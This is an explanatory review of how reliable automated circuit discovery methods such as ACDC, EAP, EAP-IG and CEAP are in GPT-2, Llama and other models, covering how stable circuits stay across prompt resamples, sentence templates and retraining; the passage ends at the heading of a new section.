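# How reliable circuit discovery in neural networks is as a basis for editing, robustness fixes and audits

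## What is a circuit, and how is one found?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers found the early circuits in language models through long series of manual experiments. Since 2023 they have had algorithms that do most of the searching, and the resulting circuits are now used in attempts to edit models, repair their weaknesses and audit them.

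All of that assumes the algorithm has found something about the model, and would find it again with somewhat different prompts or settings. Most of the evidence for or against this assumption comes from small and mid-sized models, especially GPT-2 small (a 12-layer language model OpenAI released in 2019), and from simple tasks with one clear right answer.

### The transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small and nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP block, a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score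 for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to predict it as the next token.

Heads and MLP blocks, the components of the graph, each read from a shared running total called the residual stream and add their output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any point as the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have written, and the heads within a layer as acting independently, with their outputs added together.

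This additivity lets researchers draw a transformer as a graph. The input to a head is a sum with one term for each earlier component, so an experimenter can change one term and leave the rest alone. Each term is an edge, a connection that carries one component's output to another. Edges can skip layers, so a head in layer 0 has a direct edge to a head in layer 11.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. The count treats a head's three inputs separately. These are the query and the key, which set where the head attends, and the value, which sets what it copies from there. The count also includes edges from the embedded prompt and edges to the logits. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the prompt to the logits, and Hanna and colleagues aim for one with 1–2% of the edges.

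### The running example: who gets the drink?

The most-studied behaviour in this literature is indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They generated the prompts from 15 sentence templates with slots for names, places and objects.

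They measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The correct name outranked the wrong one 99.3% of the time, although the model put only 49% of its total probability on the correct name, since many other words could follow. *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide, recommends the logit difference over plain probability because most effects of an intervention add up linearly in logits, whereas probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere.

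The circuit Wang and colleagues worked out by hand has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) use that signal to steer later heads away from "John". Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers copy the name only when an experimenter has knocked out the regular ones.

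To find such parts, an experimenter needs a second prompt in which the behaviour is missing. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". Because neither "Mary" nor "John" now repeats, the model gives them about equal probability and the logit difference falls to around zero. The original is called the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. They share the same grammar and scene, so any differences inside the model should have to do with the repeated name.

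### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. It is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing or resample ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three passes through the model. The experimenter runs the clean prompt and stores all activations, does the same with the corrupted prompt, and then runs the clean prompt again with one activation swapped for its corrupted value. This swap tests whether that part of the model is necessary for the behaviour, while putting a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

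For a single edge *e* the experimenter swaps only the term that one component sends to one other, while every other receiver still gets the clean output. Write *a* for the clean activation on the edge, *a′* for the corrupted one and *M* for the logit difference. The score is

S(e) = M(clean run with a′ in place of a) − M(clean run)

In an example with invented numbers, the edge from an S-inhibition head to a name-mover head carries an activation of 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted prompt. Real activations are vectors, but a single number keeps the example simple. The clean logit difference is 3.5. Patching in 0.5 makes the name mover attend more to "John", and the logit difference drops to 2.0. The edge's score is 2.0 − 3.5 = −1.5, a large effect.

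Exact scores take a lot of compute. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put it at two forward passes for every edge on every prompt. That makes about 65 million passes for GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts, and larger models have more edges and slower passes.

### ACDC: prune one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the hand procedure with an algorithm they call ACDC. It starts from the whole graph, *G*, and works backwards from the logits to the prompt. At each component it goes through the incoming edges, tentatively corrupts one, and checks how much further the output has moved from that of the full model. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions match and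 grows as they part. With *H* for the graph as pruned so far, ACDC removes edge *e* for good if

KL(G ‖ H without e) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the user sets. Whatever survives is the circuit. A higher τ gives a smaller one.

On the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found every one of them. But Conmy and colleagues report that the algorithm is sensitive to its settings, including the order in which it visits edges, which changed the result in one of their experiments. Order matters because ACDC never restores an edge, so each test depends on which edges it has already removed. If it has removed the edge from one of two redundant heads, the other head starts to matter. ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer,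 such as the negative name movers, which it found only at very small thresholds.

### EAP: estimate every patch at once

ACDC still needs a forward pass for each test. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a cheaper estimate. Instead of performing each patch, one can compute how steeply the output changes with each activation and extrapolate along that slope. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to all edges of the graph and called it edge attribution patching, or EAP. The score is the first-order Taylor approximation of the patching effect:

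S(e) ≈ (a′ − a) · g

where *g* is the gradient of *M* on the clean prompt with respect to the input of the receiving component. One backward pass yields this gradient for every edge at once, so a pair of prompts costs two forward passes and one backward pass however many edges the model has.

In the invented example, suppose the logit difference is nearly flat around the clean value, with a slope of 0.2. EAP then estimates the effect as (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.2 = −0.3, but the real patch gave −1.5. A user who keeps only edges with scores above 0.5 in absolute value would discard this one.

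Errors of this kind are common and go in both directions. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with real patching scores on a task of completing Python documentation in a very small model. They found only a weak relation (R² = 0.27), and EAP's estimates for the outlying edges were too large. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two classes of failure in gradient estimates that can cause a search to miss important components. Even so, Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered hand-drawn circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks they tested. They note that the hand-drawn circuits are an imperfect reference, so this comparison is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

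### EAP-IG: average the slope along the way

Hanna and colleagues addressed the flat-slope problem with a technique called integrated gradients (IG). Rather than take the slope only at the clean prompt, EAP-IG takes it at several points on a straight line between the corrupted and the clean prompt and averages:

S(e) ≈ (a′ − a) · (1/m) · Σ g(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

Here *x* and *x′* are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, *g(·)* is the gradient at the blended input, and *m* is the number of steps. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough.

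To continue the example, say that the slopes at the five points are 1.48, 1.16, 0.84, 0.52 and, at the clean end, 0.20. Their average is 0.84, and the estimate becomes −1.5 × 0.84 = −1.26. That is close to the true −1.5, and the edge now survives the cut. (The toy case flatters the method. EAP-IG blends whole prompts, so in a real model all activations shift together and the average slope need not match the effect of patching one edge.)

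Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, the circuits from EAP-IG reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from EAP. This is because EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with real patching scores (above 0.8 on every task) and agreed better with them about the top few dozen edges, which matter most to a small circuit, even though EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's.

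The averaging also lets users score edges by KL divergence. EAP cannot do this because it takes gradients on the clean prompt, where the unpatched model is compared with itself, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero for every edge. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds that researchers usually judge a finished circuit by KL divergence, so scoring edges by KL makes the search optimise the same quantity used to test the circuit.

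### Score, average, select

Behind their differences these methods share a pipeline, which Méloux and colleagues write out as a problem of statistical estimation. First, score each edge on each pair of prompts: S(e, x, x′). Second, average over a dataset of *n* pairs:

Ŝ(e) = (1/n) · Σ S(e, xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

The third step applies a selection rule *A* with settings Λ to all the averages, which gives the circuit C = A(Ŝ, Λ). ACDC interleaves the steps, because it averages the KL divergence over the prompts inside each test. Ŝ uses a sample of prompts to estimate the quantity of interest, the average over all prompts of the relevant kind.

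Scoring involves the most choices. The user has to pick a level of detail for the graph, a measure of the output, a way to compute the effect (patching, EAP or EAP-IG), and replacement values for the removed activations. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues substitute one name, while Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the sentence and average the activations over many such prompts from the same template. Others set activations to zero, which Wang and colleagues advise against because later components may rely on the usual average value. But on two toy transformers with a known algorithm built in, ACDC did poorly with corrupted prompts and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros, at any threshold. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants of patching in the literature and little consensus on which to use.

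Averaging scores over prompts requires choosing which prompts to include and how many. Hanna and colleagues used 1,000 sentences for IOI and 190 for a task about capital cities. The mean and median can also rank the same edges differently if a few prompts produce very large scores.

Once the edges are scored, researchers choose which to keep by setting a threshold or a number of edges, then either taking the highest-scoring edges or building the circuit by greedy search. Ranking by absolute score keeps edges that work against the answer, while ranking by signed score drops them and makes the circuit look better at the task than the full model. The highest-scoring edges may not form a connected graph. Hanna and colleagues delete any head that receives no edge from the rest of the circuit, which left nothing of EAP's 100- and 200-edge circuits for subject–verb agreement (where "The keys on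 the cabinet" should continue with "are").

Selection also turns small differences in score into all-or-nothing ones. If the threshold is 0.5, an edge with an average score of 0.51 is in the circuit and one with 0.49 is out. A slightly different set of prompts could swap them. Circuits do change when researchers resample the prompts, often substantially.

### Two numbers: faithfulness and overlap

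Once the pipeline has returned a circuit, the usual test is to corrupt everything else. Edges in the circuit carry their clean activations, and all other edges carry corrupted ones. If the circuit really does the work, the model should still answer "Mary". Faithfulness expresses how nearly it does so, as the circuit's change in output divided by the full model's change:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

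Here *b* is the full model's logit difference on clean prompts, *b′* is its value on corrupted prompts, and *m* (not the number of steps above) is its value with only the circuit intact. With invented numbers, if the full model scores 3.5 on clean prompts and 0.1 on corrupted ones, and the circuit alone scores 3.0, faithfulness is 2.9 / 3.4, or about 0.85. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers can exceed 1. Hanna and colleagues ask for at least 0.85. On IOI, with the logit difference as the score, EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6, while edges chosen by real patching quickly passed 0.8. Among other weaknesses, faithfulness depends on how the experimenter corrupts the remaining edges, so values from different protocols may not be comparable.

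Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model. To compare two circuits with each other, researchers mostly use the Jaccard index, the number of edges the two share divided by the number of edges in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical circuits have a Jaccard index (J) of 1, and circuits with no common edge have an index of 0. Values in between understate the share of edges that two circuits have in common, because the denominator includes the unshared edges of both. For two circuits of equal size, that share is 2J / (1 + J). An index of 0.56 means that about 72% of each circuit's edges are also in the other, 0.23 means about 37%, and 0.8 about 89%. For example, if two 100-edge circuits share 72 edges, each has 28 edges that the other lacks, so the index is 72 / 128, or about 0.56.

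Two sets of 100 edges picked at random from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would share about a third of one edge on average, so even an index of 0.23 is far above chance. Chance is a weak baseline, though, because circuits for quite different tasks in that model often had an index of 0.05 to 0.15 in the comparison by Hanna and colleagues. Circuits for close variants of the Greater-Than task had about 0.4, so two circuits for the same task that reach only 0.23 are less alike than circuits for closely related tasks can be. The index also gives every edge equal weight, so losing the edge from the prompt to the first MLP block, on which faithfulness depends heavily, lowers the index no more than losing a marginal edge.

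### What people want circuits for

The first use is editing. If a circuit shows where a model stores or computes something, an engineer could change only that part, without retraining the model. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), for example, uses EAP-IG to find the subgraph behind a behaviour as part of a method for updating a model's knowledge. For such an edit, the circuit needs to contain the parts that matter and few that serve other purposes.

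Circuits could also help with robustness fixes. Wang and colleagues write that understanding a model's mechanisms should make it easier to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and to find and fix its errors, among other things. If a circuit shows that a model depends on a superficial cue, someone could weaken that dependence directly. The fix has to work on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit, which is a stronger requirement than faithfulness on the original prompts.

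Auditors would use a circuit as evidence about how a model reaches its outputs. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audits GPT-2 small on IOI, partly because the model gets some prompts wrong (its accuracy was 79.7% in that study) and partly because the findings can be checked against a known circuit. Méloux and colleagues mention safety audits and compliance with laws that require explanations as proposed uses, but warn that a single unstable circuit could give an auditor unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

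## How much does a circuit change when the same method is run again?

Running the same method on a new sample of prompts changes the edges' average scores, which may change the circuit. One possible reason is that the scores are noisy, in which case more prompts or a better scoring method would make the circuits agree. Another is that the model processes some prompts through different parts than others, so the circuit found for the task is a blend that depends on which prompts were sampled. Experiments from 2026 suggest that both happen.

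### How much one edge's score varies between prompts

Méloux and colleagues first scored the edges of GPT-2 small on individual IOI and Greater-Than prompts, using actual activation patching rather than a gradient estimate. For each edge they computed the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of its score across prompts divided by the absolute value of its mean. The CV was often about 0.5, so if patching an edge changes the output by 1.0 on average, changes of 0.5 or 1.5 on single prompts are common.

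EAP's scores had a smaller mean and standard deviation than the exact ones, but the mean shrank more, so the relative spread (CV) grew and often exceeded 1. If the scores were normally distributed, a CV of 1 would mean that about one prompt in six gave the edge a score with the opposite sign to its mean. Méloux and colleagues conclude that a gradient estimate adds a lot of noise to an effect that already varies from prompt to prompt.

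These figures are for single prompts, but averaging over many prompts reduces the spread. Over 1,000 prompts (the number Hanna and colleagues used for IOI), the standard error of an edge's average score is 1.6% of its value if the CV is 0.5 and 3.2% if the CV is 1, which is fairly precise for any one edge.

How much a circuit changes between runs depends on how noisy each edge's score is and on how many edges have averages near the threshold. If the edge that scored 0.51 against a threshold of 0.5 has a true average of 0.51, its measured average falls below the threshold in about one run in nine with a CV of 0.5, and in about one run in four with a CV of 1. An edge with a true average of 0.6 would practically never drop out in either case. The CV alone therefore isn't enough to tell how stable the circuit will be, and finding out requires rerunning the whole search.

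### Rerunning the search on resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues did this with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the particular sample. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with replacement, so that some prompts were repeated and others left out. They ran EAP-IG from scratch on each dataset and computed the Jaccard index for pairs of the resulting circuits. They also ran the search on new datasets from the same task generators, and on paraphrased prompts. The models were GPT-2 small, Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, and the version of Llama-3.2-1B that Meta tuned to follow instructions.

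On average over models and tasks, the index was 0.561 for bootstrap resamples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The averages cover very different cases:

| Model | Task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small | Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
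| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement is probably an artefact of the circuit's small size. In a separate comparison of settings on fixed data, the circuit for this task had a single edge under almost every setting, and a circuit that small is easy to find again.

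The circuits in the Llama models were less stable than those in GPT-2 small, and Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. The evidence for that is thin. With the one-edge circuit excluded, IOI is the only task in the table with a bootstrap figure for all three models (0.67 for GPT-2 small, 0.39 and 0.34 for the Llama models). The Llama circuits for IOI were also small. On fixed data, EAP-IG returned seven edges in each Llama model and 20 in GPT-2 small. Two seven-edge circuits that share four edges have a Jaccard index of 0.40, so the low figures mean that about three edges changed each time.

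More seriously, many of the Llama circuits were inaccurate. Méloux and colleagues also report circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. For bootstrap circuits on IOI, it was 0.11 in GPT-2 small but 0.66 and 0.69 in the two Llama models, where it was 0.80 and 0.75 on subject–verb agreement. The instability of circuits that fail this often is weak evidence about the stability of circuits that work. The Greater-Than circuits are better evidence, because their error was only 0.21 in both Llama models and varied little between resamples. Their index was still just 0.42 and 0.33, so circuits with quite different edges did about equally well.

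It is also odd that circuits were much more stable across new datasets than across bootstrap resamples on nearly every task. A bootstrap resample is meant to imitate a fresh draw from the same source, so if the datasets are the same size, the two procedures should make circuits vary by about the same amount. Méloux and colleagues suggest that single edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts. But a fresh draw contains sampling noise too, so it seems more likely that the two experiments differed in something else, such as the size or make-up of the underlying data. The circuit errors fit this explanation, since the error for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.66 with bootstrap resamples and 0.15 with new datasets.

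The paraphrase average also leaves out subject–verb agreement, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase that task's very simple prompts. On the five model–task pairs that have all three figures, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

How much circuits change under resampling varies. For small circuits from EAP-IG, the index ranges from about 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the model, the task and how the prompts are drawn. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only the one-edge circuit in their own results meets this standard.

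They caution that the index could be low even if the most important edges stay the same and only less important ones change. They also argue that the problem isn't limited to EAP-IG, since other methods also average over a finite sample and apply a cut-off.

### A less noisy score

Some of the instability comes from EAP-IG's formula. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variance that researchers had tended to lump together. Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when the prompts are redrawn from the same distribution. Rephrasing variance is the change when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is the difference in a fixed circuit's faithfulness from prompt to prompt. A circuit can score well overall and terribly on particular prompts, which Wu and colleagues consider mostly harmless because the extreme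 values come from dividing by a number close to zero.

Conductance-based EAP (CEAP) is a new score meant to reduce resampling variance. EAP-IG gives the slope at every step between the two prompts the same weight, even though the edge's activation may move a lot during one step and hardly at all during another. A slope at a point where the activation barely moves should have little influence on the score.

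Number the points on the path from 0 (corrupted) to *K* (clean). Write *a(k)* for the edge's activation at point *k* and *g(k)* for the slope of the output with respect to that activation. The two scores are

EAP-IG: S(e) ≈ Σ g(k) · (a(K) − a(0)) / K

CEAP: S(e) ≈ Σ g(k) · (a(k+1) − a(k))

with both sums running from *k* = 0 to *K* − 1. CEAP weights each slope by the distance the activation actually travels in that step. If the activation moves by the same amount in every step, the two formulas give the same result. (Both measure the change from corrupted to clean, so the sign is the reverse of the earlier formula. Edges are ranked by absolute score here, so it makes no difference.)

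A small example based on the proof by Wu and colleagues shows what can go wrong with equal weights. It has two edges and a path with three steps.

- The activation on edge A rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3. The slope of the output is 1, then 0, then 1. Its real contribution is therefore 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3.
- The activation on edge B rises by 1 in each step, and the slope is always 1/3. Its real contribution is 1.

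CEAP returns exactly these numbers. EAP-IG multiplies A's total rise of 5/3 by its average slope of 2/3 and gets 10/9, while B gets 3 × 1/3 = 1. It therefore ranks A above B, although patching B would change the output more. (The proof prints the two scores as 10/3 and 3, which leaves out a common factor of 1/3 but doesn't affect the order.)

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks edges by their true effect when the output is a sum of separate contributions. Transformers add contributions in the residual stream, but later layers process the sum nonlinearly, so the guarantee holds only approximately in a real model.

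The theorem is about ranking edges correctly and doesn't cover variance. Wu and colleagues believe that CEAP's circuits are more stable because CEAP ranks edges more accurately, and that EAP-IG acts as a noisy version of CEAP. This is plausible because activations move along the path more unevenly for some prompts than for others, so EAP-IG's error also varies between prompts, which adds noise to the average.

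Their experiment supports the idea. It covered IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in Pythia-160M (160 million parameters), GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, with each sentence template kept separate. For each task they took about 10,000 prompts, drew four subsets of 1,000, ran both methods on each subset and compared each method's four circuits in pairs. Over a range of circuit sizes, CEAP had a higher Jaccard index than EAP-IG or about the same. Both methods used 200 steps, while Hanna and colleagues had found five sufficient, so EAP-IG's extra variance can't be explained by too few steps.

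CEAP takes about as much compute to run as EAP-IG, and its circuits were about as faithful. Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of consistent improvement to the faithfulness test, which corrupts all the edges outside a circuit. This pushes the model's activations off the path along which the scores were computed.

### Different sentence templates, different circuits

Keeping the templates separate in that experiment mattered because Wu and colleagues found that changing the template can change the circuit almost completely. They ran CEAP separately on each of 1,000 prompts from one task, written in many templates. They then compared all 1,000 circuits at a size where the circuits were reasonably faithful on average (within 0.2 of a perfect score).

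The clearest result was for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to template. Within a group they overlapped substantially, and between the groups the overlap was almost zero. One pair of prompts, beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", had circuits of 712 and 754 edges with a Jaccard index of 0.126. Wu and colleagues report that templates also separated the circuits on the other tasks, and in Pythia-160M. They add that Franco and colleagues (2026) saw template dependence with a different discovery algorithm. (IOI in GPT-2 small is a harder case to judge, since even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's total, did not meet the faithfulness target there.)

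There may be two groups because the templates differ in where they put the noun that decides the verb. In some, such as "The teachers the parent", it is the last word of the prompt, so the information about singular or plural is already at the position where the model has to predict the verb. In others, such as "The senator from the cities", it comes earlier, and attention heads have to carry that information forward. If this guess is right, GPT-2 small solves two rather different problems that linguists both call subject-verb agreement.

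Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because different templates engage different circuits and the number of possible templates is unlimited. They worry that people who adjust a circuit to steer a model can't predict what will happen on templates they haven't tried. They also consider the use of several circuits a defect in the models. A person can solve every IOI prompt with one procedure (list the names, drop the repeated one, give the other), so, they argue, a model that needs several circuits is using redundant algorithms.

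The weak step in Wu and colleagues' argument is inferring unlimited circuits from unlimited templates. In the subject–verb agreement task, 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version, produced two groups. A short list of circuits could still cover a task if the number of groups stops growing as researchers add templates. If it keeps growing, Wu and colleagues are right. They acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to tell which templates share a circuit, and suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit.

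It might also be possible to train models that use a single circuit per task. Wu and colleagues tested this with the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues (2025), small models of Python code that have smaller circuits because training forces most of their weights to zero. Sparsity didn't help much. On a task that requires closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, circuits for different templates had an average index of 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a sparse model with a similar test loss. Making the models even sparser raised the overlap between templates, but on this task the overlap between entirely different tasks rose about as much, so the sparser models may just be reusing the same few parts for everything.

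### Why paraphrasing looked harmless before

These results seem to conflict with the paraphrase figure of 0.799 from Méloux and colleagues. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of that paper for the finding that paraphrases can yield dramatically different circuits, but in the published averages paraphrasing has the smallest effect of the three changes. Differences between the two experiments could explain most of the disagreement.

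The most important difference is that Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Averaging can completely hide a circuit's dependence on the prompt template. Suppose a model uses 400 edges for template A and 400 other edges for template B. If every dataset is half A and half B, every run returns a similar mixture of the two sets, and the index is close to 1. If one dataset contains only A and the other only B, the index is 0, even though the model is the same. A high index between mixed datasets therefore means that the mixture is reproducible, not that any single prompt uses all of it.

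The prompts also differed. The paraphrase experiment left out subject–verb agreement, the task where the near-zero overlap appeared. Many of the templates for that task use different grammatical constructions, such as "The senator from the cities" and "The teachers the parent", which few people would call paraphrases of each other.

Circuit size may also matter. The circuits in the single-prompt experiments on GPT-2 small had several hundred edges, while most of Méloux and colleagues' circuits had fewer than 30. The top few edges could be the same across many wordings even if the next few hundred are not.

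The single-prompt comparison is usually more relevant to people who want to use a circuit, because a deployed model receives one prompt at a time. Agreement between datasets may be enough for researchers who want to publish a circuit that others can reproduce, as long as they state which templates they mixed.

### How much single prompts have in common

Wu and colleagues looked at edges. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked the same question about nodes, which they defined either as whole components or, in finer detail, as neurons, the individual units inside an MLP block. They tested five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions.

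For each of 1,000 prompts per task they scored all nodes with EAP-IG and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. They then defined the task circuit *S* as the nodes that appear in at least a given share *P* of the prompt circuits, and measured reuse as

Reuse@P = (1/n) · Σ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where *Cᵢ* is the circuit for prompt *i* and *n* is the number of prompts. In words, it is the average fraction of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit.

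Suppose four prompts have these four-component circuits: {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e}, {a, b, f, g} and {a, c, h, i}. With *P* at 50%, the task circuit is {a, b, c}, the components that appear in at least two of the four circuits. The task circuit contains 3/4 of the components in each of the first two circuits and 2/4 in each of the other two, so reuse, the average of these fractions, is 0.625.

With *P* at 50%, the median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. When Li and Subramani used RelP, a method that replaces the gradient with a relevance signal passed back layer by layer, the medians were 78.4% and 4.5%.

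A stricter definition of the task circuit lowers both figures. Mean reuse under EAP-IG was 60.8% when a component had to appear in at least 85% of prompt circuits, and 38.5% when it had to appear in all of them. Neuron reuse was below 2% at a 75% requirement and practically zero at 85%.

The component reuse figure is less impressive than it looks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is about 23 of them. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the components in EAP-IG's task circuits were MLP blocks, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of those. Any two selections of 23 from those 26 blocks must share at least 20, whatever the prompts. The reuse is high partly because MLP blocks matter on almost every prompt. They also matter for almost every task, which is a problem for editing one behaviour without changing others.

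Neurons have the opposite problem. The models have between about 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so each prompt's circuit contains at least 23,000. A reuse of 3.9% means that roughly 900 of those also belong to the task circuit. That is far more than chance would produce, since almost no neurons picked at random for each prompt would appear in half of the prompt circuits. On most tasks, though not on IOI, setting the shared neurons to zero reduced accuracy much more than zeroing an equal number of other neurons. So most tasks have a small common core, and the other 96% of each prompt's circuit is specific to that prompt or to a minority of prompts.

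Li and Subramani found that building circuits from features instead of neurons made them only slightly more consistent across prompts in Gemma 2 2B. Features are directions in a model's activations that researchers extract with a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder, hoping that each one matches a single concept.

### Reruns on image models

Work on vision transformers, which process pieces of an image the way a language model processes tokens, suggests that gradient estimates don't cause most of the instability. EAP-IG, CEAP and RelP all estimate the effect of a patch, whereas ACDC measures it by carrying out each patch. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) adapted ACDC to two vision transformers. For each image class, such as "zebra", it used 128 images that the model classified correctly. The corrupted versions were images in which software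 had cut out the object and filled the hole with plausible background.

Circuits found for the same class from different samples of images had a Jaccard index of 0.6 to 0.8. They shared a core of edges and differed in the rest, but were clearly more similar to each other than to circuits for unrelated classes.

When Żukowska and colleagues ran ACDC on different samples of 128 images, a fifth to two-fifths of the combined edges changed between samples, even though the method involves no gradient estimate. That is more stable than most of the bootstrap results for the Llama models, but no more stable than GPT-2 small on IOI. The comparison is rough because they merged the separate inputs of all the heads in a layer into one, which divides the number of edges by roughly the number of heads per layer and leaves fewer ways for two circuits to differ. They interpret the changes as redundancy in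 the model, with several partly overlapping subgraphs able to do the same job. Sampling noise could also explain the changes, since 128 images is a small sample and each of ACDC's pruning decisions depends on earlier ones. Repeating the runs with many more images would help to separate the two explanations, because noise should shrink as the sample grows and redundancy need not.

### When the model itself changes

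So far the model has stayed fixed, but developers keep training their models, and a user may want to know whether a circuit found last month still applies. The evidence on this is more indirect.

Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with public checkpoints, through its main training run. Reuse across prompts peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training text and then declined. If other models behave similarly, longer training makes it harder to describe a task with one set of nodes. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama were about as stable under resampling as those in the original, but the two models could still have different circuits.

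*Circuit Condensation*, by Senthil Kumar (2026), shows how much a little training can change a circuit. The method repeatedly removes the weakest edges, then trains a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights) so that the model reproduces its original outputs through the remaining edges. A round counts only if task accuracy stays within five percentage points of the full model's and general text prediction gets at most 5% worse.

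Across four behaviours and eight models of up to four billion parameters, the search with a training step found smaller circuits than EAP-IG found in the original models in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without the training step, the same search found larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so most of the reduction came from changes to the weights. On IOI, the trained model needed 24 attention heads, while a comparable circuit in the original model needed 61.

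This training was designed to shrink circuits, and ordinary fine-tuning may disturb them much less. Senthil Kumar cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning preserved a circuit's function but changed the heads that carried it out, and others in which it made an earlier localization out of date. He also cites Rai and colleagues and Bali and colleagues (both 2026) on circuits that vary across datasets or refitted models. His own results show that a model can keep nearly the same accuracy and general ability while the circuit behind a behaviour changes a great deal. Tests of the model's outputs would therefore not show that a circuit has gone out of date, and anyone relying on the circuit would have to rerun the search after each round of training.

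## Do different methods find the same circuit?

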